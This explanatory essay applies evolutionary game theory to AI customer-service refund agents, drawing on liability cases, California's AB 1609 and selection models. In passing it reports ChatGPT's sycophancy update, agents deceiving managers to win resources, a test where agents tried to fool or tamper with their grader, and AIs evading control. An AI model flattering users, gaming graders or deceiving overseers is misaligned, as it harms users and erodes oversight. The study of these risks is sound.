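OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

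User approval then influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Most of its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

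The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The update was in use for too short a time to show whether flattered users would have stayed longer. They might have, in which case even a perfect measure of retention would have rewarded a model that was bad for them. Flattery is different from generosity in this respect, because the customer can enjoy it without gaining anything from it. OpenAI's response was to add tests for sycophancy and to commit to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. (A later section discusses training models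 to win an audience's approval.)

Promising money may be the easiest way for a refund agent to win a customer's approval. The customer's good rating will already be in the data if the company later refuses to pay, although a court can make it pay for such promises.

### When courts enforce a chatbot's promises

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but the airline refused.

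In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

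Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Honouring the chatbot's answer would have saved it C$161, as well as staff time and bad publicity. But few customers would pursue a refund for 15 months. If only one in twenty did so and won, refusing would cost a company about C$41 per mistaken promise on average, far less than the C$650.88 it would pay to honour each one. The legal risk would change the company's decision only if combined with the loss of goodwill.

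Liability also affects which agents companies will use. It raises the cost of an agent that promises too much, so a company might forbid its agent to promise anything. But a promise that a court will enforce is more credible, so an honest retailer can gain customers by letting its agent make one.

A Chinese case had the opposite result. An AI system invented a university campus, insisted that the campus existed and offered compensation if it was wrong. The user, surnamed Liang, sued the developer. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim because an AI cannot make a legally binding statement of intent on its own, and the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG says the court ruled in January 2026 and neither side appealed.

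The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. Neither treated the AI as a legal person, and the Canadian tribunal based its ruling on the airline's carelessness about its own information, not on a contract made by the chatbot. Liang was using a general AI system to look up a university, and the system's offer of compensation had nothing to do with any service the developer sold. A refund agent that misstates its store's policy is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to the system Liang used.

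### California's right to reach a human

California has legislated against one kind of guardedness, in which an agent saves money by wearing customers down. The law, *AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers who live in California. During regular business hours, a business must let customers ask for a human agent. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day.

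The law also bars these businesses from presenting a chatbot as a human, and requires a clear disclosure if the chatbot would probably mislead a reasonable person. Large companies therefore cannot legally avoid the machine penalty by hiding that their agent is an AI.

The rule giving claimants a right to a human takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose that a quarter of a guarded agent's claimants then ask for a person, that each request costs $8, and that nobody asks if the agent pays immediately. Generosity then saves $2 per claim. The limit on exploiters rises from 4.8% to 9.5% when G is $12, and from 16.7% to 20.8% when G is $18. However, the human can still deny the refund, and a cheat whom the agent has refused can try again with a person.

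Enforcement may be weak. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable measures designed to comply. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each stranded customer counts as a separate violation. If so, stranding 1,000 customers could cost a company almost $10 million, but if a whole month of failures counts as one violation, the fine would be trivial for a business of this size.

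The final rule is also looser than earlier versions, one of which required access to a human within five minutes. In April 2026, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) objected to a proposed ban on telephone holds of five minutes, or of more than ten minutes in total. The law as passed calls for a good-faith effort to keep each wait after the first connection to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

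Some sellers of AI agents will share the cost of these transfers. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A seller with this pricing earns more when its agents settle claims without human help, and the quickest way to settle a claim is often to pay it at the retailer's expense.

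## Two populations of AI designs and customer strategies

The limits in the previous section treat the exploiters' share of claims as fixed. In practice it changes, because customers make more false claims when they hear that agents pay without asking, and companies make their agents more guarded when false claims cost them money. A model of this process needs one population of AI designs and another of customer strategies.

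Most of the earlier models have a single population, in which anyone can meet anyone else and everyone has the same options. But a refund agent never asks another refund agent for a refund, and it cannot make a false claim. The two sides also earn different amounts from the same transaction. They change at different speeds, because a company can replace its agent overnight while customers may keep their habits for years. Each side also copies only its own kind. A retailer compares its profit with other retailers' profits, so selection does not depend on whether an exploiter earns more than the agent it cheats.

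Separate populations can also change which outcomes are possible. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give an example in which two players do best by acting differently. They earn 10 each if both choose C, 12 each if one chooses C and the other D, and nothing if both choose D. If everyone in a single population follows the same strategy, they can average at most about 10.3 each, by choosing C six-sevenths of the time. With two populations, one side can always choose C and the other always D, so everyone earns 12.

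### A refund market that goes in circles

Suppose a refund agent is either generous or guarded, and a customer is either fair or exploiting. They meet at random, and neither knows the other's type in advance. The table gives the company's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Fair customer | Exploiting customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous agent** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Guarded agent** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

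Let g be the share of agents that are generous and f the share of customers who are fair. A generous agent earns 3f − 2(1 − f) = 5f − 2 on average and a guarded one earns 2f, so the generous agent is ahead by 3f − 2. A fair customer earns 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g and an exploiter earns 4g, so the fair customer is ahead by 1 − 2g. The replicator dynamics for the two populations are therefore

g' = g(1 − g)(3f − 2)

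f' = f(1 − f)(1 − 2g),

where g' and f' are the rates at which the two shares change.

The share of generous agents, g, grows only while more than two-thirds of customers are fair, and the share of fair customers, f, grows only while fewer than half of agents are generous. Both shares stay constant at g = 1/2 and f = 2/3, where companies earn 1.33 and customers earn 2.

From any other mixture of all four types, the market circles this rest point. Suppose half the agents are generous and 90% of customers are fair. Generous agents do better than guarded ones, so they spread, and exploiting them becomes worthwhile for customers. When the fair share has fallen to two-thirds, 84% of agents are generous. Companies then start switching back to guarded agents, but exploitation keeps growing until only 35% of customers are fair. The generous share then falls to 16% while the fair share recovers, and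 the market eventually returns to where it started.

The path returns exactly to its starting point because the product g(1 − g)f²(1 − f) stays constant. As g changes, it shifts the product's logarithm at the rate (1 − 2g)(3f − 2), and the change in f shifts it at the same rate with the opposite sign. Markets that start farther from the rest point follow larger loops.

### Rewarding generosity brings more exploitation

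Suppose a generous agent now earns 4 from a fair customer instead of 3, perhaps because grateful customers come back more often. The generous agent's advantage becomes 4f − 2, so the rest point moves to f = 1/2, while g stays at 1/2. The share of generous agents is therefore unchanged, even though they earn more from fair customers, and the exploiters' share of customers rises from a third to a half.

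Generosity spreads at first because, with two-thirds of customers fair, a generous agent now earns 2 while a guarded one still earns 1.33. But exploitation becomes more profitable as generous agents become more common, and customers stop switching to it only when g is back at one half. That value of g depends only on the customers' payoffs, which haven't changed, so the share of fair customers has to adjust instead, until generous agents earn no more than guarded ones.

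Companies earn less at the new rest point, 1 instead of 1.33, even though one of their payoffs has gone up and none has gone down. Customers still earn 2.

These figures are also the averages for a market that keeps cycling. The generous share ends each full cycle where it began, so the periods when generosity had the higher payoff must cancel those when it had the lower. The fair share therefore averages exactly its value at the rest point. The same is true of the generous share and of both sides' payoffs.

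Raising the share of generous agents requires changing customers' payoffs. If closing some cheats' accounts cuts the payoff from exploiting a generous agent from 4 to 3.5, the rest point moves to g = 2/3 and f stays at 2/3. Although the only change is a penalty on some customers, it raises customers' average payoff to 2.33, while companies still earn 1.33. If the payoff from exploitation falls below 3, customers always do better by being fair, so the circling stops, with every agent generous and every customer fair.

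### How much the cycles depend on the equations

Small changes to these equations destroy the perfectly closed cycles. If companies and customers change in monthly steps, based on the previous month's results, each side overshoots a little and the swings grow. If a small fraction of them switch at random, the swings shrink and the market settles near the rest point. In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) studied two species that help each other and found that different versions of the replicator dynamics can give different results. They argue that the right version depends on how individuals change.

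The equations also assume populations so large that chance plays no part. Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, point out that most theory about similar oscillations between hosts and parasites makes this assumption. But a market may have only ten large retailers. At the low point of the cycle described above, one or two would have generous agents, and a single bankruptcy could remove the design until someone tried it again.

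The prediction that companies and customers will keep changing strategies in response to each other is therefore more reliable than the prediction that these changes will form a regular cycle. In this game, whichever combination of strategies is most common, one side can gain by changing its strategy.

### Adding an agent that screens customers

The pattern might not hold if a third design checks every customer at a cost of d, is generous to fair customers, and treats exploiters as a guarded agent would. This design earns 3 − d from a fair customer and −d from an exploiter, or 3f − d on average. At the original rest point, it earns 2 − d while the other two designs earn 1.33, so it can enter if d is below 2/3.

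This assumes perfect screening. If the agent misjudges 10% of customers of each kind, d has to be below 0.53. With a 50% error rate, the agent is only guessing, so screening isn't worth any cost.

Suppose screening is accurate and d is 0.2. The new screening design spreads because it earns 1.8 at the rest point. Exploiters get nothing from it, while fair customers get 3, so more customers become fair. But each check still lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. Once more than 90% of customers are fair, a plain generous agent earns more, because it loses less to the few remaining exploiters than it would lose by checking every customer. If everyone is fair, generous agents earn 3, screening agents 2.8 and guarded agents 2.

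Companies therefore start dropping the checks. When guarded agents have almost disappeared and more than three-quarters of the rest are generous without screening, exploitation becomes profitable again. The market then cycles around a new rest point, where a quarter of agents screen, three-quarters are generous and 90% of customers are fair. Güth and Kliemt's buyers gave dishonest sellers a similar opportunity when they stopped checking sellers once most were honest.

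Screening still raises companies' earnings from 1.33 to 2.5 and customers' earnings from 2 to 3 at the new rest point. Cheaper checks reduce exploitation further, since the exploiters' share at the rest point is d/2. The share of agents that screen stays at a quarter however cheap the checks are, because it depends on the customers' payoffs.

Song and colleagues studied a design close to this one, Discriminatory proposers, which offered half the money only to receivers who insisted on it. These AIs could predict each receiver's behaviour perfectly and at no cost, and they never changed their own strategy, so the model cannot show companies that stop screening once it has worked.

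### Why no mixture is evolutionarily stable

*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, first published in 1980) proves that an evolutionarily stable strategy cannot involve randomising when opponents always have different roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder. A company and its customer also always have different roles, so the result applies here.

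At the rest point of the original game, generous and guarded agents earn the same. If a few more companies choose generosity, the two designs still earn the same, because companies do not meet one another and customers have not yet reacted, so nothing directly pushes the share of generous agents back to its earlier level. In a single population, by contrast, a strategy that becomes more common meets itself more often, which can reduce its payoff. Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) give a short proof along these lines that a stable pair of strategies must be a strict Nash equilibrium. This rules out randomising, because a player who randomises could switch to one of the actions it mixes without losing anything.

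The refund game has no strict Nash equilibrium:

- when agents are generous and customers fair, a customer gains by exploiting;
- when agents are generous and customers exploit, a company gains by becoming guarded;
- when agents are guarded and customers exploit, a customer gains by becoming fair;
- when agents are guarded and customers fair, a company gains by becoming generous.

Therefore, no state of this market is evolutionarily stable. Adding the screening design does not change this, because a company whose customers are all fair gains d by dropping its checks.

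### When both sides act on preferences

So far each agent and customer has had a fixed strategy. Tu and Juang instead extend Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model of preferences, including its visibility p, to games between separate populations. Newcomers may enter several populations at once. They fail if any newcomer type earns less than the residents of its own population, because that type will die out and the others will lose whatever they gained from it.

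One of their examples is Richard Dawkins's game about parental care, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are "coy" or "fast". The payoffs differ from those of the refund game, but each side ranks the four outcomes in the same order as its counterpart in the refund game. A faithful male corresponds to a fair customer, and a fast female to a generous agent.

Tu and Juang showed that faithful males and fast females can be a stable combination when preferences are fully visible, even though a male would earn more by philandering. Their argument also works for refunds. Suppose agents are willing to be generous only if they are certain the customer will be fair. A customer who exploits even occasionally then meets guarded agents and earns at most 1, while fair customers earn 3. Agents have no reason to change either, since 3 is the most any agent can earn. If newcomers enter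 on both sides and the new customers exploit the new agents, the new agents die out.

Visible preferences also prevent the combination of guarded agents and fair customers from being stable. Tu and Juang proved that a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Guarded agents and fair customers earn 2 and 1, respectively, when both could earn 3.

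When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as in a single population. The refund game has only one Nash equilibrium, the mixture with g = 1/2 and f = 2/3. Tu and Juang's results imply that this mixture is stable if everyone maximises their own payoff. This at first seems to contradict Selten.

This is because their residents can adjust. If 1% of agents are newcomers that are always generous, the other agents can be generous 49.5% of the time instead of 50%, which keeps the total at one half. The newcomers then earn as much as the residents, and this definition of stability allows ties. The definition also assumes, like the earlier models, that behaviour settles long before preferences change. The cycles are therefore more likely in a market of fixed designs than in one where agents and customers quickly find their best response to current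 conditions.

Tu and Juang's theorems are less conclusive about partial visibility. When p is close to zero, an outcome in which nobody randomises can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium. None of the four combinations in the refund game is one, so none can be stable. When p is close to 1, generosity with fairness meets their efficiency condition, but the theorems guarantee stability only for efficient outcomes that are also strict Nash equilibria, and this one is not a strict Nash equilibrium. As a rough guide, if agents are guarded with every exploiter they recognise and generous otherwise, a customer who always exploits earns 4(1 − p). When p is above 1/4, that is less than the 3 a fair customer earns.

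Imperfect visibility can also preserve an outcome that is worse for one side. Suppose companies earn 5 under either of two refund procedures, while customers earn 5 under one and 10 under the other, and both sides get nothing if they use different procedures. The worse procedure is unstable with full visibility but can last at any lower p, because companies gain nothing by helping to replace it.

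Adding a third population, such as the developers who supply the AI models, makes stability harder. Tu and Juang give examples of efficient strict equilibria that fail because newcomers in two populations can gain at the expense of the third. They prove stability under the stronger condition that no group can change its behaviour without reducing its members' total payoff.

### Which side gains from changing slowly

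In the equations, each side's rate of change is multiplied by a number that represents its speed. Gokhale and Traulsen note that changing the speeds does not move the rest points. In the refund game, it also leaves the averages over a full circle unchanged, but it changes the size of the swings. The table shows results for a market that starts with half the agents generous and 90% of customers fair.

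| Relative speed | Range of the generous share | Range of the fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally fast | 16–84% | 35–90% |
| Customers eight times as fast | 37–63% | 35–90% |
| Companies eight times as fast | 0.2–99.8% | 35–90% |

If companies redesign their agents much faster than customers change their habits, nearly the whole market can switch from generous to guarded and back.

Speed has a greater effect on who benefits when a game has two stable outcomes and each side prefers a different one. Biologists had mostly expected the faster species to do better, which they call the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll who has to run to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species help each other, the slower one is likely to get more of the benefit. (This is a different Bergstrom from the one who studied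 assortativity.)

For example, suppose either the retailer's agent or the customer must document a fault before a refund goes through. The refund is worth 2 to each side, and doing the work subtracts 1. If one side does all the work, it earns 1 and the other earns 2. If they share it, each earns 1.5, and if neither does it, both get nothing. In the two stable outcomes, either agents always do the work or customers always do. Each side prefers to leave the work to the other if more than two-thirds of the other side will do it.

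Suppose customers change more slowly than agents. If few on either side are willing to do the work, both sides have reason to do more, but agents change first and customers then no longer need to. If nearly everyone is willing, both sides have reason to do less, and agents stop first, leaving the work to customers. There are four times as many starting points with both shares of willing members below two-thirds as with both above it, so the slower side is more likely to avoid the work.

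In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) explain that evolving slowly allows a species to commit to threats. This resembles the commitment effect of a visible preference, although here the species is committed only because it cannot change quickly.

Gokhale and Traulsen later reproduced the result for pairs, with one species evolving eight times as fast as the other, but found the opposite in groups of twenty. In a large group someone else will probably do the work, so the point at which both sides start to do less falls from 67% to about 6%. Most starting points are then above that point, where the faster side has the advantage. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also reverse the effect. A retailer has far more customers than a customer has retailers, so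 the result for pairs may not apply to retail.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) added chance and rare new strategies. In a game with the same payoffs as the documentation example, the slower side again had an advantage in the short run. In the long run, a larger population or stronger selection became an advantage, even though both make evolution faster. Generation time and the rate of new strategies made no difference in the long run. But with 50 members on each side, the long run began only after about 1,000 to 10,000 generations. If a generation is a monthly software update, that is at least 83 years, so the short-run result is more relevant to companies.

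Veller and colleagues also studied games that cycle, as the refund game does, and found that the faster side does better. In their model, when new strategies are rare, each population usually has only one strategy and has to wait for someone to try a better one. If companies are the slow side, the refund market spends most of its time in the two states that companies want to leave, generous agents facing exploiters and guarded agents facing fair customers. If these last equally long, companies average 0 and customers 2.5. If customers are the slow side, the market is mostly in the other two states and both sides average 1.5, so each side earns more when it is the faster one.

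This may change when customers adapt to each retailer separately. Damore and Gore modelled hosts and symbionts in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, using a structured population, where individuals do not all mix at random. If the symbionts evolve much faster, the result is the same as if the host moved first and the symbionts responded. Suppose a retailer is the host and its own customers respond quickly to its agent. A generous retailer will soon have mostly exploiters and earn −2, while a guarded one will have fair customers and earn 2.

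A retailer that screens also has fair customers and earns 3 − d, which is more than a guarded retailer earns if d is below 1. It also has a reason to keep screening when customers respond to each retailer separately, because its own customers would start exploiting it if it stopped. If customers instead meet agents at random, a retailer that stops screening saves all of d, while the extra exploitation it encourages falls on every generous agent in the market.

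## Whether deployed AI agents fit the model's assumptions

The refund market in the previous section and the models before it depend on assumptions about how designs spread. Biologists can often take these assumptions for granted, but AI agents fit some of them poorly.

| Assumption | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designs vary, and companies copy the successful ones | Good | Software copies exactly, and rivals borrow ideas |
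| Payoffs decide which designs spread | Partial | Companies act on measurements, which can be wrong |
| Agents act on stable preferences | Partial | Choices are fairly consistent in simple games but shift with wording |
| Behaviour settles before preferences change | Often poor | A company can change its agent before customers have adjusted |
| Newcomers are rare in a large population | Often poor | A few base models underlie many agents |
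| Change is blind | Poor | Companies choose designs for a purpose |

### Natural selection or breeding?

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. AI agents in a market can meet all three, because retailers use different models and prompts, profitable agents get more work, and agents can be copied exactly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), two market rules were enough to produce two different kinds of agent.

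In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued from Lewontin's conditions that competition will favour selfish AIs. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* as follows. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or others return the favour. Hendrycks considers these circumstances unlikely for advanced AIs.

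Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Many breeds became meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so today's systems are domesticated. If AIs began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

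They also warn that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight. A guarded refund agent resembles a guard dog, which is obedient to its owner and unfriendly to strangers. Under domestication, deployers' wishes determine which agents spread, but deployers may or may not want generous ones.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic rather than selfish. For a refund agent, the result depends on who selects it. An agent that spreads by pleasing shoppers may give away too much of the retailer's money, while one that spreads by pleasing the retailer's finance department may refuse honest claims.

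The argument continued in 2026. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes two of their objections to the comparison with domestication:

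- Farmers select animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does.
- Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for engagement or for evading filters.

Boudry answers the first objection by pointing to chess computers, which have become far better than any human player but no harder to control. He answers the second by saying that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that their variety makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. This reply is weaker for refund agents, because retailers mostly have the same aim. Thousands of separate retailers could all end up with a guarded agent if it made each of them more money.

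In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a refund agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 claims. A test of 10,000 claims has a 90% chance of finding no such mistake, but the agent will make about ten in a million claims. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a measurable test of when a deployed system has become able to evolve, since regulators cannot otherwise tell the two scenarios apart.

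### Machines that make more of themselves

Even when every company seeks profit, a design that is bad for people can spread if buyers cannot recognise it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows this in a model of an economy where machines make both consumer goods and new machines.

Each machine's software contains a number, h. The first h units of the machine's output become new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. In the efficient economy h is 1, so each machine replaces itself and people consume everything else. If a small error gave one machine in a thousand an h of 1.01, and nothing limited their spread, machines with that software would make up half of all machines after about 700 rounds of production.

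If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, the price of the self-promoting machines falls and firms use them less. These machines then reproduce more slowly than the efficient ones and eventually disappear.

If buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's output, prices can stop the spread of machines that multiply much faster than normal, but not of those that multiply slightly faster. Suppose machines that would multiply 10% faster are easy to spot, and lower prices slow their growth by 20%. Machines that would multiply 1% faster look almost normal, so prices might slow them by only 0.2%, and they spread. Ely and Szentes prove that as the difference from normal gets smaller, the effect of prices always shrinks faster than the advantage in reproduction. The efficient economy is therefore unstable if the signal has any noise at all. In the only stable outcome, machines make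 only machines and people consume nothing.

A refund agent does not build other refund agents, so the result does not apply to it directly. The result is more relevant to AI agents that help a company choose, write or train its next agents. A coding agent with a slight bias towards its own developer's models could spread them without anyone noticing. But companies have defences that the theoretical model leaves out, such as inspecting code or getting a second opinion from a rival developer's model.

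### Selection by human judgment

Companies can also select the wrong designs by misjudging them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, and defines each AI's fitness as the share of computing power that people give it.

A design's long-run success depends on its own fitness and that of its descendants. Suppose one design triples its numbers in the first generation but its successors only replace themselves, while another design and all its successors double. After ten generations, the first line has grown 3-fold and the second 1,024-fold. Average fitness can also fall over time, because an AI may design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every design has at least a fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that only ever copies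 itself. A company could come close to meeting this copying condition by keeping its old versions in use alongside the new ones.

However, the fittest design may not be the most useful one. If real usefulness and successful deception both raise people's ratings of an agent, selection favours the highest combined score. For example, a refund agent that earns 6 points for its work and 3 for misleading reports to its managers would get more computing power than one that earns 8 points for its work alone. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though AIs could still find ways to score well without being useful.

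Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. But an agent's spread can depend on this when a manager reads the agent's own reports before renewing its contract. Renewal can then select for successful deception even if the agent doesn't want to be renewed.

AI agents have already tried to influence their evaluations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), cites a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties make AIs behave well only if their strength falls within a certain range. If the penalties are too weak, AIs still benefit from behaving badly, and if they are too strong, AIs benefit more from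 appearing well behaved or evading control than from behaving well.

### Agents that fail together

Copies of one AI model share its faults, so one new trick could defeat them all at once. Lo and Zhao show that such shared failures can favour AI that benefits people. In their model, an aligned instance of an AI uses some of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to copy itself. After a shared failure, humans may restore the instances that helped them.

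Suppose that in four years out of five, each aligned instance leaves two copies and each self-directed instance leaves three. In the remaining year, a failure shuts them all down, and people restore only the aligned ones. A fully self-directed line grows fastest until the first failure, when it dies out. The line that grows fastest in the long run has 60% aligned instances.

This depends on people knowing which instances helped them. In the same example, if people restore every aligned instance and more than about 43% of the self-directed ones, the fastest-growing line has no aligned instances. Alignment also loses its advantage if AIs learn to restore themselves. And people may stop checking which instances helped, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefits.

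In the refund market, restoration could mean that a retailer renews an agent's contract after a wave of fraud. Generous agents would benefit only if the retailer considered how they had treated honest customers as well as how much money the agents had lost.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

The models assume that an agent has preferences and acts on them. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models behaved as if they were maximising expected utility, but doubt that this evidence is conclusive. In one set of tests in 2024, the best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on questions about strategic economic reasoning. Later language models reason much better, but this does not guarantee that their preferences are stable.

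The evidence on wording is less encouraging. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that used language models' choices to estimate their dislike of inequality and their patience. The choices had a clear structure in simple settings, but they changed with how the question was framed and became less stable in longer, more complex tasks.

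Selection can still work on agents whose preferences shift, as long as one design earns more on average than another. If an agent's behaviour depends on its deployer's prompt, we can treat the model and the prompt together as one design. Behaviour that depends on the customer's wording is more of a problem. Suppose a retailer's agent pays 10% of false claims that customers state plainly and 60% of those told with a sad story. Cheats will learn to tell sad stories, so the retailer's losses will depend mostly on the 60% rate.

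Training can make preferences more stable. Lu and colleagues, who found GPT-4o to be overly cooperative in economic games, calculated the best choices for two kinds of player, a self-interested one and *Homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if both sides acted as it does. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each player's choices and the reasoning behind them.

They tested the models on a different task, setting prices for two competing sellers. The table compares each model's prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller would gain if it alone changed its price.

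| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| *Homo moralis* | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The prompt changed the original model's prices the most and the *Homo moralis* model's the least. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the agents less sensitive to wording, at least in this task.

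In theory, a *Homo moralis* seller, which considers what would happen if both sellers charged its price, should charge more than the competitive price because both would then earn more. However, the trained *Homo moralis* model charged less when the prompt stressed competition. It may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes customers, who are not players in the pricing game. This would benefit customers but reduce deployers' profits. In the price version of the effort game with m = 0.5, for example, two sellers earn 0.444 each at the competitive price of 0.667, but 0.420 each if both charge 0.60.

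Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. When a user mentioned trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. A company that trains its agent to be tough on refund fraud should therefore check how the agent behaves in its other work.

### One disposition or many rules

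An agent with preferences has to work out what they imply in each case, while following a fixed rule takes almost no thought. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds this difference to Bester and Güth's effort game and finds that, in a single game, the fixed rule outcompetes preferences.

The earlier example with m = 0.5 shows how this can happen. Agents with α = 1/3 each put in an effort of 0.750 and earn 0.469. A newcomer that puts in 0.750 whoever its partner is earns the same without using resources to work out its choice, so it spreads. Once most agents follow this rule, few agents respond to a partner's preferences, and the commitment effect disappears. An agent that always puts in 0.688 then earns 0.473 and spreads in turn. The fixed efforts continue to fall until they reach 0.667, the effort of self-interested agents.

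The result changes when agents play many different games. Fixed rules need a separate number for each game, while an agent that cares about the other side can use one α in all of them. In the paper's simulations, a large enough penalty on each extra number restored general preferences, which could be altruistic or spiteful depending on the mix of games. Penalizing complexity also works against the secret handshake, because a newcomer needs a more complicated strategy to treat its own kind differently than to always do the same thing.

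A retailer has a similar choice. Suppose it costs $300 to write and test a rule for one kind of claim, and $30,000 to train and test an agent with a general disposition to treat customers fairly. Rules are cheaper if there are fewer than 100 kinds of claim. Rules suit late parcels and double charges, which are common and easy to define. A general disposition is more useful for unusual complaints that nobody anticipated. It also costs the retailer less if the model's developer has already paid for most of the training.

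### Fast updates and few models

The models also assume that behaviour settles before preferences change. A retailer can change its agent's prompt in a minute, but customers may need months to notice. If customers move a tenth of the remaining way to their new behaviour each month, they are halfway there after about seven months and 90% of the way after about 22. A company that replaces its agent every month judges each version mainly on customers' reactions to earlier ones.

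Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI agent could choose to alter its own preferences if it expected the change to help it achieve its current goals. A negotiating agent, for example, might temporarily make itself stubborn in the middle of a deal. The models do not cover this case because they treat preferences as fixed during each interaction.

New dispositions are often not rare either, because many deployed agents share a base model. If one model handles 40% of all refund claims, releasing a new version of it can take a new disposition from nothing to 40% of the market in a day.

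This could help cooperation start. In the earlier example with recognition errors, conditional cooperators could enter a population of defectors only if they made up more than about 2.7% of it. A major model update would easily affect more than that share of agents, but a single retailer's private prompt would not.

It also makes small trials less informative. In the refund game, if 90% of customers are fair, generous agents earn 2.5 in a small trial and guarded agents earn 1.8. That lead could disappear if a developer then made its model generous everywhere and customers began to exploit its generosity.

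### Choosing a disposition on purpose

AI agents fit the assumption of blind variation least well, because companies choose their agents' dispositions and try to predict the results. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model also choose with the results in mind when they reward managers for sales as well as profit to make rivals cut output.

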